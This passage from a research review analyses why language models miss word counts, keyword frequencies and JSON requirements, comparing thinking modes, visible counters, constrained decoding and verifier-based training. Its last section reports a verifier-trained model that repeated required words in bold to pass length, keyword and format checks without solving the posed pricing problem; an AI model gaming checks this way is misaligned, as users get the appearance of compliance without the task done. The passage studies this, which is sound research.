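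Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning distracts models from the constraints. In small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they measured how much attention went to the constraint's words in the prompt while the model wrote its answer. Attention to those words fell after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning made the answer worse. Some decline is unavoidable because a fixed total of attention is split among all the tokens, and reasoning adds hundreds more. The model can also attend to a copy of the constraint in its own reasoning, which this measure would miss.

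The quality of the reasoning may be another explanation. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models asked to reason mostly paraphrase the instruction. Qwen2.5 7B's reasoning averaged only 80 tokens on ComplexBench, and asking it to reason cut its average score over seven benchmarks from 72.6% to 68.3%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for meeting their constraints, its reasoning grew to 299 tokens and its average score rose to 73.4%. Compared with direct answers, the trained model scored higher on ComplexBench (77.4% against 74.5%) but lower on IFEval (70.1% against 72.8%). Better reasoning seems to have helped this model more with working out which instructions applied than with meeting simple, checkable requirements. But a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters gained 13 points on IFEval,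 so the pattern isn't universal.

### Models trained to reason about mathematics

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark that adds one to three checkable constraints to each math problem. It has 420 prompts and 15 kinds of constraint, including word limits, keyword frequency, bullet counts, bans on commas and required endings. They tested 23 open reasoning models, none of them current. The best, Qwen3 14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of prompts.

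They also compared three reasoning models with the chat models from which other researchers had trained them. On IFEval, scores fell from 90.4% to 78.7%, from 81.0% to 58.0% and from 80.0% to 57.1%. These losses of 12 to 23 points are far larger than the 0.55 to 3.52 points that Qwen3 lost with thinking switched on. Much of the weakness of early reasoning models therefore probably came from their training, which concentrated on mathematics and code, and little came from thinking before answering.

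MathIF also provides data to test whether constraints fail together in models that think. Fu and colleagues published individual and joint pass rates for prompts with two and three constraints. The table compares the joint rates with those expected if constraints failed independently (the individual rate squared for two constraints or cubed for three), averaged over the 23 models.

| Constraints per prompt | Predicted joint pass rate | Measured |
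|---|---|---|
| Two | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Three | 16.9% | 17.1% |

The prediction closely matches the observed result. Unequal difficulty could hide a link between failures, because the true prediction is lower when a prompt mixes easy and hard constraints and higher when some prompts are harder than others. Still, there is no sign that thinking makes constraints fail together. Knowing which constraints failed would be more useful, but the study doesn't report pass rates by type.

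Fu and colleagues argue that long reasoning itself weakens compliance, because it puts more text between the constraint and the answer. In three models, responses with longer traces met fewer constraints. Difficulty could also explain this, since harder problems produce longer traces, and Qwen3 32B met all its constraints on 73% of primary-school problems but only 18% of competition problems. Two of their experiments avoid this problem. When they made a model with 1.5 billion parameters continue by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, its pass rate declined steadily. When they trained the same model with different caps on response length, its joint pass rate was 19.0% with the tightest cap and 14.3% with the loosest, a difference of 20 prompts. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of reasoning and its effect, and in Qwen3, longer traces were associated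 with slightly more success on exact forms.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace had a larger effect. It raised the joint pass rate of Qwen3 32B from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems the model solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder doesn't make a model better at counting, so many of the failures without one must have had another cause, such as losing track of the instruction during a long calculation. The benefit varied widely among models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 4.5 points, and the individual pass rate of Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B rose by less than one point.

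### What is known about frontier models

No published study appears to report pass rates by constraint type for a 2026 frontier model with thinking on and off. The Qwen3 and Hunyuan results come from small open models, and the Claude comparison uses a model released in early 2025. Several newer studies cover part of the question.

In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models receive conflicting instructions with different levels of authority and must work out which to obey. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort, a much larger gain than any on IFEval. Because the task depends on sorting out priorities, this gain may be weak evidence that thinking helps models meet a word count. More thinking also didn't always help, as some models drafted an answer and rechecked every instruction over thousands of tokens without changing the result.

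The same study shows that a model can still reason when its reasoning setting is off. Two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, and recovered at medium and high effort. With reasoning off, they worked through the problem in the visible reply, but at low effort they stopped doing so. On a test of exact-format instructions, visible working would break a word limit or a JSON requirement, so turning reasoning on could raise the score merely by moving the same work out of the reply.

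*ComplexIF* varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. At high effort, nine responses reached that limit and counted as failures. Other settings also affected the score. At medium effort, the model scored 16.5% at one sampling temperature and 18.2% at the temperature used for the main results, a gap about as large as the average change that thinking made to Qwen3's score.

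Scores by constraint type exist for current models, but they compare one model with another. *LIFT* (2026) found that models with similar averages had different strengths. Kimi K3 scored 98% on constraints about code snippets, compared with 73% to 83% for three other frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell behind on lists and tables.

Mao and Chen attribute the success of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on deeply nested constraints to explicit reasoning, since both ran at high effort, but they didn't run either model without it. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering but scored 6% or less at the same depth, so reasoning alone isn't enough.

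The closest thing to a comparison of exact word counts with and without thinking comes from two separate benchmarks. Mao and Chen tested GPT-5.5 at high effort, and *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, which sets word counts as well as JSON requirements, tested it with reasoning effort set to none. The benchmarks use different prompts and differ in how strict their limits are, so comparing their scores wouldn't measure the effect of thinking. Running either benchmark at both settings would measure that effect.

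## What remedies reveal about the cause

External counters, constrained decoding and training with verifiers are better tests of the cause than retries, self-correction, planning prompts or rewritten prompts, because they are more specific remedies. If poor counting is the cause, giving the model a count should help it meet word limits and keyword-frequency requirements, but not help it end with a required phrase or produce valid JSON.

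### Giving the model a count

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, interrupted models after each sentence, inserted the exact length of the text so far, and let them continue. The prompt explained the inserted number. Targets ranged from 100 to 400 words or from 5 to 30 sentences. The table gives results with and without these counts.

| Model and task | Average error, words | Within 10 words | Average error, sentences | Exact number of sentences |
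|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, summaries | 60.6 → 21.2 | 6.1% → 47.5% | 3.8 → 0.6 | 35.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, biographies | 55.1 → 9.2 | 8.6% → 73.7% | 2.7 → 0.1 | 26.4% → 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 32.8 → 16.2 | 14.3% → 43.2% | 2.9 → 0.3 | 46.6% → 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 51.7 → 22.0 | 10.2% → 45.2% | 4.9 → 0.8 | 24.5% → 80.2% |

The counter cut the average word error by at least half in all four cases, so the lack of a reliable count causes much of the failure on length, but not all of it. With a sentence target, the model gets the total at the point where it has to decide whether to stop. Llama had the right number there and still missed the target about 20% of the time. With a word target, the model has to fit its last sentence into the space left without further help, so the remaining errors could come from either counting or planning.

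Xiao and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their own summaries. The errors grew with length. Llama estimated words better than tokens, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. This supports the link between counting and length control, but the comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show whether a model misjudged the length of the same summaries that missed their targets.

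The results without the counter don't fit the tokenization explanation well. Under that explanation, token limits should be easier than word limits, because a model's position signal counts tokens. But in four of the six combinations of model and task, the average error was larger for token limits, even though the numerical targets were the same and 100 words usually make a longer text than 100 tokens. Llama's summaries missed token targets by 108.7 tokens on average and word targets by only 32.8 words. People rarely ask for a number of tokens, so practice with a unit may matter more than whether the position signal counts it.

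### Counting down word by word

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) has the model do the counting itself in the visible text. Before each word, the model writes how many words remain, so a five-word answer might read "5 Keepers 4 lit 3 the 2 lamp 1 nightly 0". A program then removes the numbers. At each step the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote, and that number always shows how much room is left for an ending.

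They asked for passages of exactly 1 to 1,000 words on any topic. The table shows how often models hit the exact number.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

These models are no longer current, but the jump is so large that it leaves little doubt that models miss exact word counts mainly because they lack a running total. Thinking mode helped much less. With an ordinary prompt, it raised Qwen3 32B from 0.6% to only 5.6%, and its average error grew. Space to count apparently helps little unless the model uses it to keep a tally tied to each word.

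The countdown also has drawbacks. o4-mini hit the exact number more often, but its average error rose from 4% to 48% of the target because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers. On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied requests with exact lengths, GPT-4.1's length score rose from 9.7% to 74.9%, while its average quality score fell from 4.8 to 4.1. (Xie and Lee claim over 95% in their abstract but report 74.9% in their results table.) When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, it scored 66.9% on length and 5.3 on quality. So even with an exact count, a model can struggle to write well at the required length.

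Researchers agree that a visible count helps but disagree about why. Xie and Lee argue that transformers can't keep a reliable count internally. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) argues that models can already count and only need a procedure, so its prompt has them count words as they write and then polish the result. Either view would explain the gain from visible counting. *LIFEBench* (2025) offers some evidence for a middle position, that models can count internally but only approximately. It told models to insert a marker after every 100 words, without giving them a counter. Most kept the intervals close to 100 in shorter texts, but some models' intervals varied much more in texts of several thousand words. This fits the approximate internal count that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

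### Whether a counter helps other constraints

If one counting problem caused models to miss different kinds of length targets, numbering the words might also help a model write the right number of sentences. *PositionID* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo. The model numbered each word, sentence or paragraph as it wrote, and each prompt set a target for only one of these units. The table gives the average error in the targeted unit.

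| What the model numbered | Words | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Words | 4.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Sentences | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Paragraphs | 21.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Numbering one unit reduced the error for that unit but increased the errors for the others. The model may have treated the visible number as its progress toward the target even when the number counted a different unit. That would explain the larger errors without assuming separate skills for counting words and sentences. Still, numbering isn't a general remedy, even for length constraints.

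A word count doesn't show how often "keeper" has appeared, so it gives a model no direct help with keyword frequency. A keyword counter would be just as easy to build, but Wang and colleagues, Xie and Lee, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't measure JSON or fixed endings alongside length. The countdown numbers would make raw JSON invalid until a program removed them. Xie and Lee needed a special rule even for computer code, which let a whole line count as one word.

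Training a model on numbered text seems to help it little when it later writes without numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Yi-6B-Chat, on a mixture of numbered and ordinary text, and then had it write without numbers. Its average word error fell only from 58.2 to 53.8, and its paragraph error rose from 5.9 to 6.8. When the model without this training wrote numbers as it went, its word error fell by 14.6. The benefit therefore comes mostly from having the count in the text as the model writes.

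### Permitting only valid tokens

Constrained decoding changes how the software picks each token. A program works out which tokens could come next under a formal grammar, such as the rules of JSON, and blocks the others. The probability of each valid token t becomes

p(t) / (total probability of all valid tokens),

and every other token gets zero. Suppose a model about to write a JSON object gives 70% to "Here", as in "Here is your JSON", 25% to an opening brace and 5% to other words. If the brace is the only valid start, its probability becomes 100%. Every finished output will parse, though one that reaches the output limit before its last brace still won't.

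The same method can enforce a word count. Software can keep the response from ending before the hundredth word and then stop it there. Wang and colleagues used this as a baseline, with zero length error by design, but the text may stop in the middle of a sentence. JSON is a much easier case because its quotation marks and braces can hold almost any content, whereas a good 100-word answer has to build toward its ending well before the hundredth word.

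Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens, can't make a model plan for a target length because it checks only whether the next token is valid. Suppose a model chooses opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. After A, 1% of its answers would naturally end at 100 words, compared with 20% after B. Most natural 100-word answers therefore start with B (2% of all answers, against 0.9% for A). But both openings are valid at the first word, so constrained decoding still picks A 90% of the time. Choosing among complete answers would solve this. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses methods that aim to do so, but they can only approximate the exact probabilities, which are impractical to calculate.

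Constrained decoding thus fixes exact-format errors but does little for another of the three kinds of failure. This is weaker evidence of separate causes than it looks, because blocking invalid tokens produces valid JSON whatever was causing the errors. It would work even if the model had been writing invalid JSON because it lost count of its braces.

### Whether format demands harm reasoning

To see how requiring a format affects accuracy, Lee and colleagues compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting system) on tests of mathematics, science and logic. They counted a right answer as correct even if its format was wrong. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with thinking off.

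| Model | Format requested in the prompt | Format also enforced by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

In open models, most of the drop in scores comes from requesting the format. The request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with the same prompt lowered them by another 1.6. GPT-5.4 nano is an exception not visible in the average. Enforcing XML lowered its mathematics score by 59.4 points, while enforcing JSON raised it by 2.2, so the problem seems to be how that model handles particular grammars.

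Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a separate writing test, requesting LaTeX lowered Qwen3 32B's quality score by 6.8 points, while writing first and converting afterwards lowered it by 0.5. With thinking mode on, the direct LaTeX version still scored 8.4 points below the free version.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. On easy arithmetic problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by at most four points in any of four models. On hard competition problems the results diverged:

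| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed instructions, prose answer | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose version asked for the same analysis as the JSON version, so longer instructions explain only part of the loss. But Haiku is a poor example of limited capacity, because its accuracy without JSON was almost the same as Sonnet's, and Fan found that much of its loss came from answers that hit the output limit. Those cut-off answers probably also explain much of the conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Haiku. Fan's JSON prompt was also demanding, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step.

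GPT-4o-mini is better evidence, because it still lost 28 points when it had four times the output budget and no answers were cut off. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the software requested the structure. It scored 60% with free reasoning, 51% with a simple JSON setting, 34% with Fan's detailed JSON and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call. There, models usually wrote only the function's values and no reasoning. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered most of the accuracy that Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had lost.

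Fan also found a loss in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition when it had to use JSON. The difference is only seven answers out of 133, so it's weak evidence that frontier models in general do worse with JSON.

Counting doesn't explain these losses, since the tasks had no length requirement and the scoring ignored most format errors. Neither study added an instruction to hit a word or keyword count, so we don't know whether requesting JSON would also make models miss those counts more often.

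### Training with verifiers as rewards

Training can test for a shared skill more directly. If a model practices only length constraints and also gets better at using a keyword a required number of times, the two tasks probably draw on something in common. Improvement on length alone would count against a shared skill.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, and held out the 58 types in IFBench for testing. Each prompt could contain several constraints. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, verifiers scored them, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. Many of the new training types involved counting, such as using a keyword or a letter N times, or writing three paragraphs with set numbers of sentences and words.

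Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The next table compares its scores on four groups of held-out constraints.

| Held-out group | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 41.1 |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 29.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 23.4 |
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 7.8 |

The count group gained least, even though training included a lot of counting practice. If training had mainly strengthened a general counting skill, we would expect the opposite. However, the count group started highest, and groups average only about 43 prompts, so its gain could be chance. The words group's much larger gain is harder to attribute to chance. Training may have taught the model to keep applying a rule to every word, as many constraints in that group require.

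Some of the apparent transfer is overlap between the training and test constraints. Both lists include a constraint to place a keyword as the mth word of the nth sentence. Both also include a constraint to use different keywords different numbers of times, although the training version has two keywords and the test version has four.

### From length to keywords

Pyatkin and colleagues came closest to testing transfer between length and keywords in runs that each left one IFEval category out of training. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the overall IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format barely changed it. Training on the remaining categories therefore didn't fully make up for leaving out length or keywords.

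The comparison can't show whether training on some categories partly transfers to others, because it uses the overall score and some categories had more room to improve. Tülu 3 rose from 68.6% to 89.3% on length after full training, but only from 94.2% to 99.2% on format. If training on other categories had no effect, leaving out length would lower the overall score by about 20.7 × 143/834 = 3.5 points, and leaving out format would lower it by about 5.0 × 157/834 = 0.9 points. The observed order is therefore consistent with no transfer, but also with some. Reporting the keyword score after training without keywords would settle whether the other categories help.

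Even training on the same constraint carried over imperfectly to different numbers. In another run, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on numbers outside the test range, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. This produced lower scores than training on the test range, while training on a wider range that included the test numbers produced equal or higher scores. If the model had learned to count sentences in general, the change of range should have mattered little.

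*VerIF* (2025) also used verifiers as rewards, combining programs with a language model judge. Its training covered length, keywords, format, content and style. Most IFEval categories improved, including some not covered in training, but length, keywords and content improved most. Fixed openings and endings showed no clear gain. This is further evidence that exact endings don't necessarily improve when length and keyword constraints do. Because the constraints were trained together, we can't tell whether training on length helped with keywords or the reverse.

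### Gains that depend on the test

Some developers train on IFEval's own checker, as Ji and colleagues did, so their gains on IFEval may not carry over to other constraints. The experiments in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* used 433 IFEval prompts for training and the other 108 for testing, so the test prompts were new but had the same types of constraint. The experiments also included a comparison with AutoIF, a method in which a language model writes both new instructions and the programs that check them.

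| Model | Training | Held-out IFEval prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval prompts | 90.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoIF | 84.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval prompts | 88.0% | 36.4% |

For Qwen, training on IFEval prompts added 16.6 points more than AutoIF on IFEval but only 0.7 more on IFBench, so most of the extra benefit was limited to familiar constraints. Llama's larger IFBench gains show that some training carries over to unfamiliar constraints, though the amount varies between models.

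Scores on several constraints can also rise without any improvement in skill. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a pricing problem about a flower shop. The response had to use "interview" at least five times, contain at least 972 words, include four other keywords and highlight at least six sections. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. This shortcut can satisfy the length, keyword and format verifiers together without careful counting, because every limit is a minimum.

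After training with verifiers alone, Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. With a second reward for answering the request well, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 with verifiers alone. The run with both rewards may also have been shorter, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. Still, much of the apparent transfer to new constraints may have come from a greater tendency to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the task.
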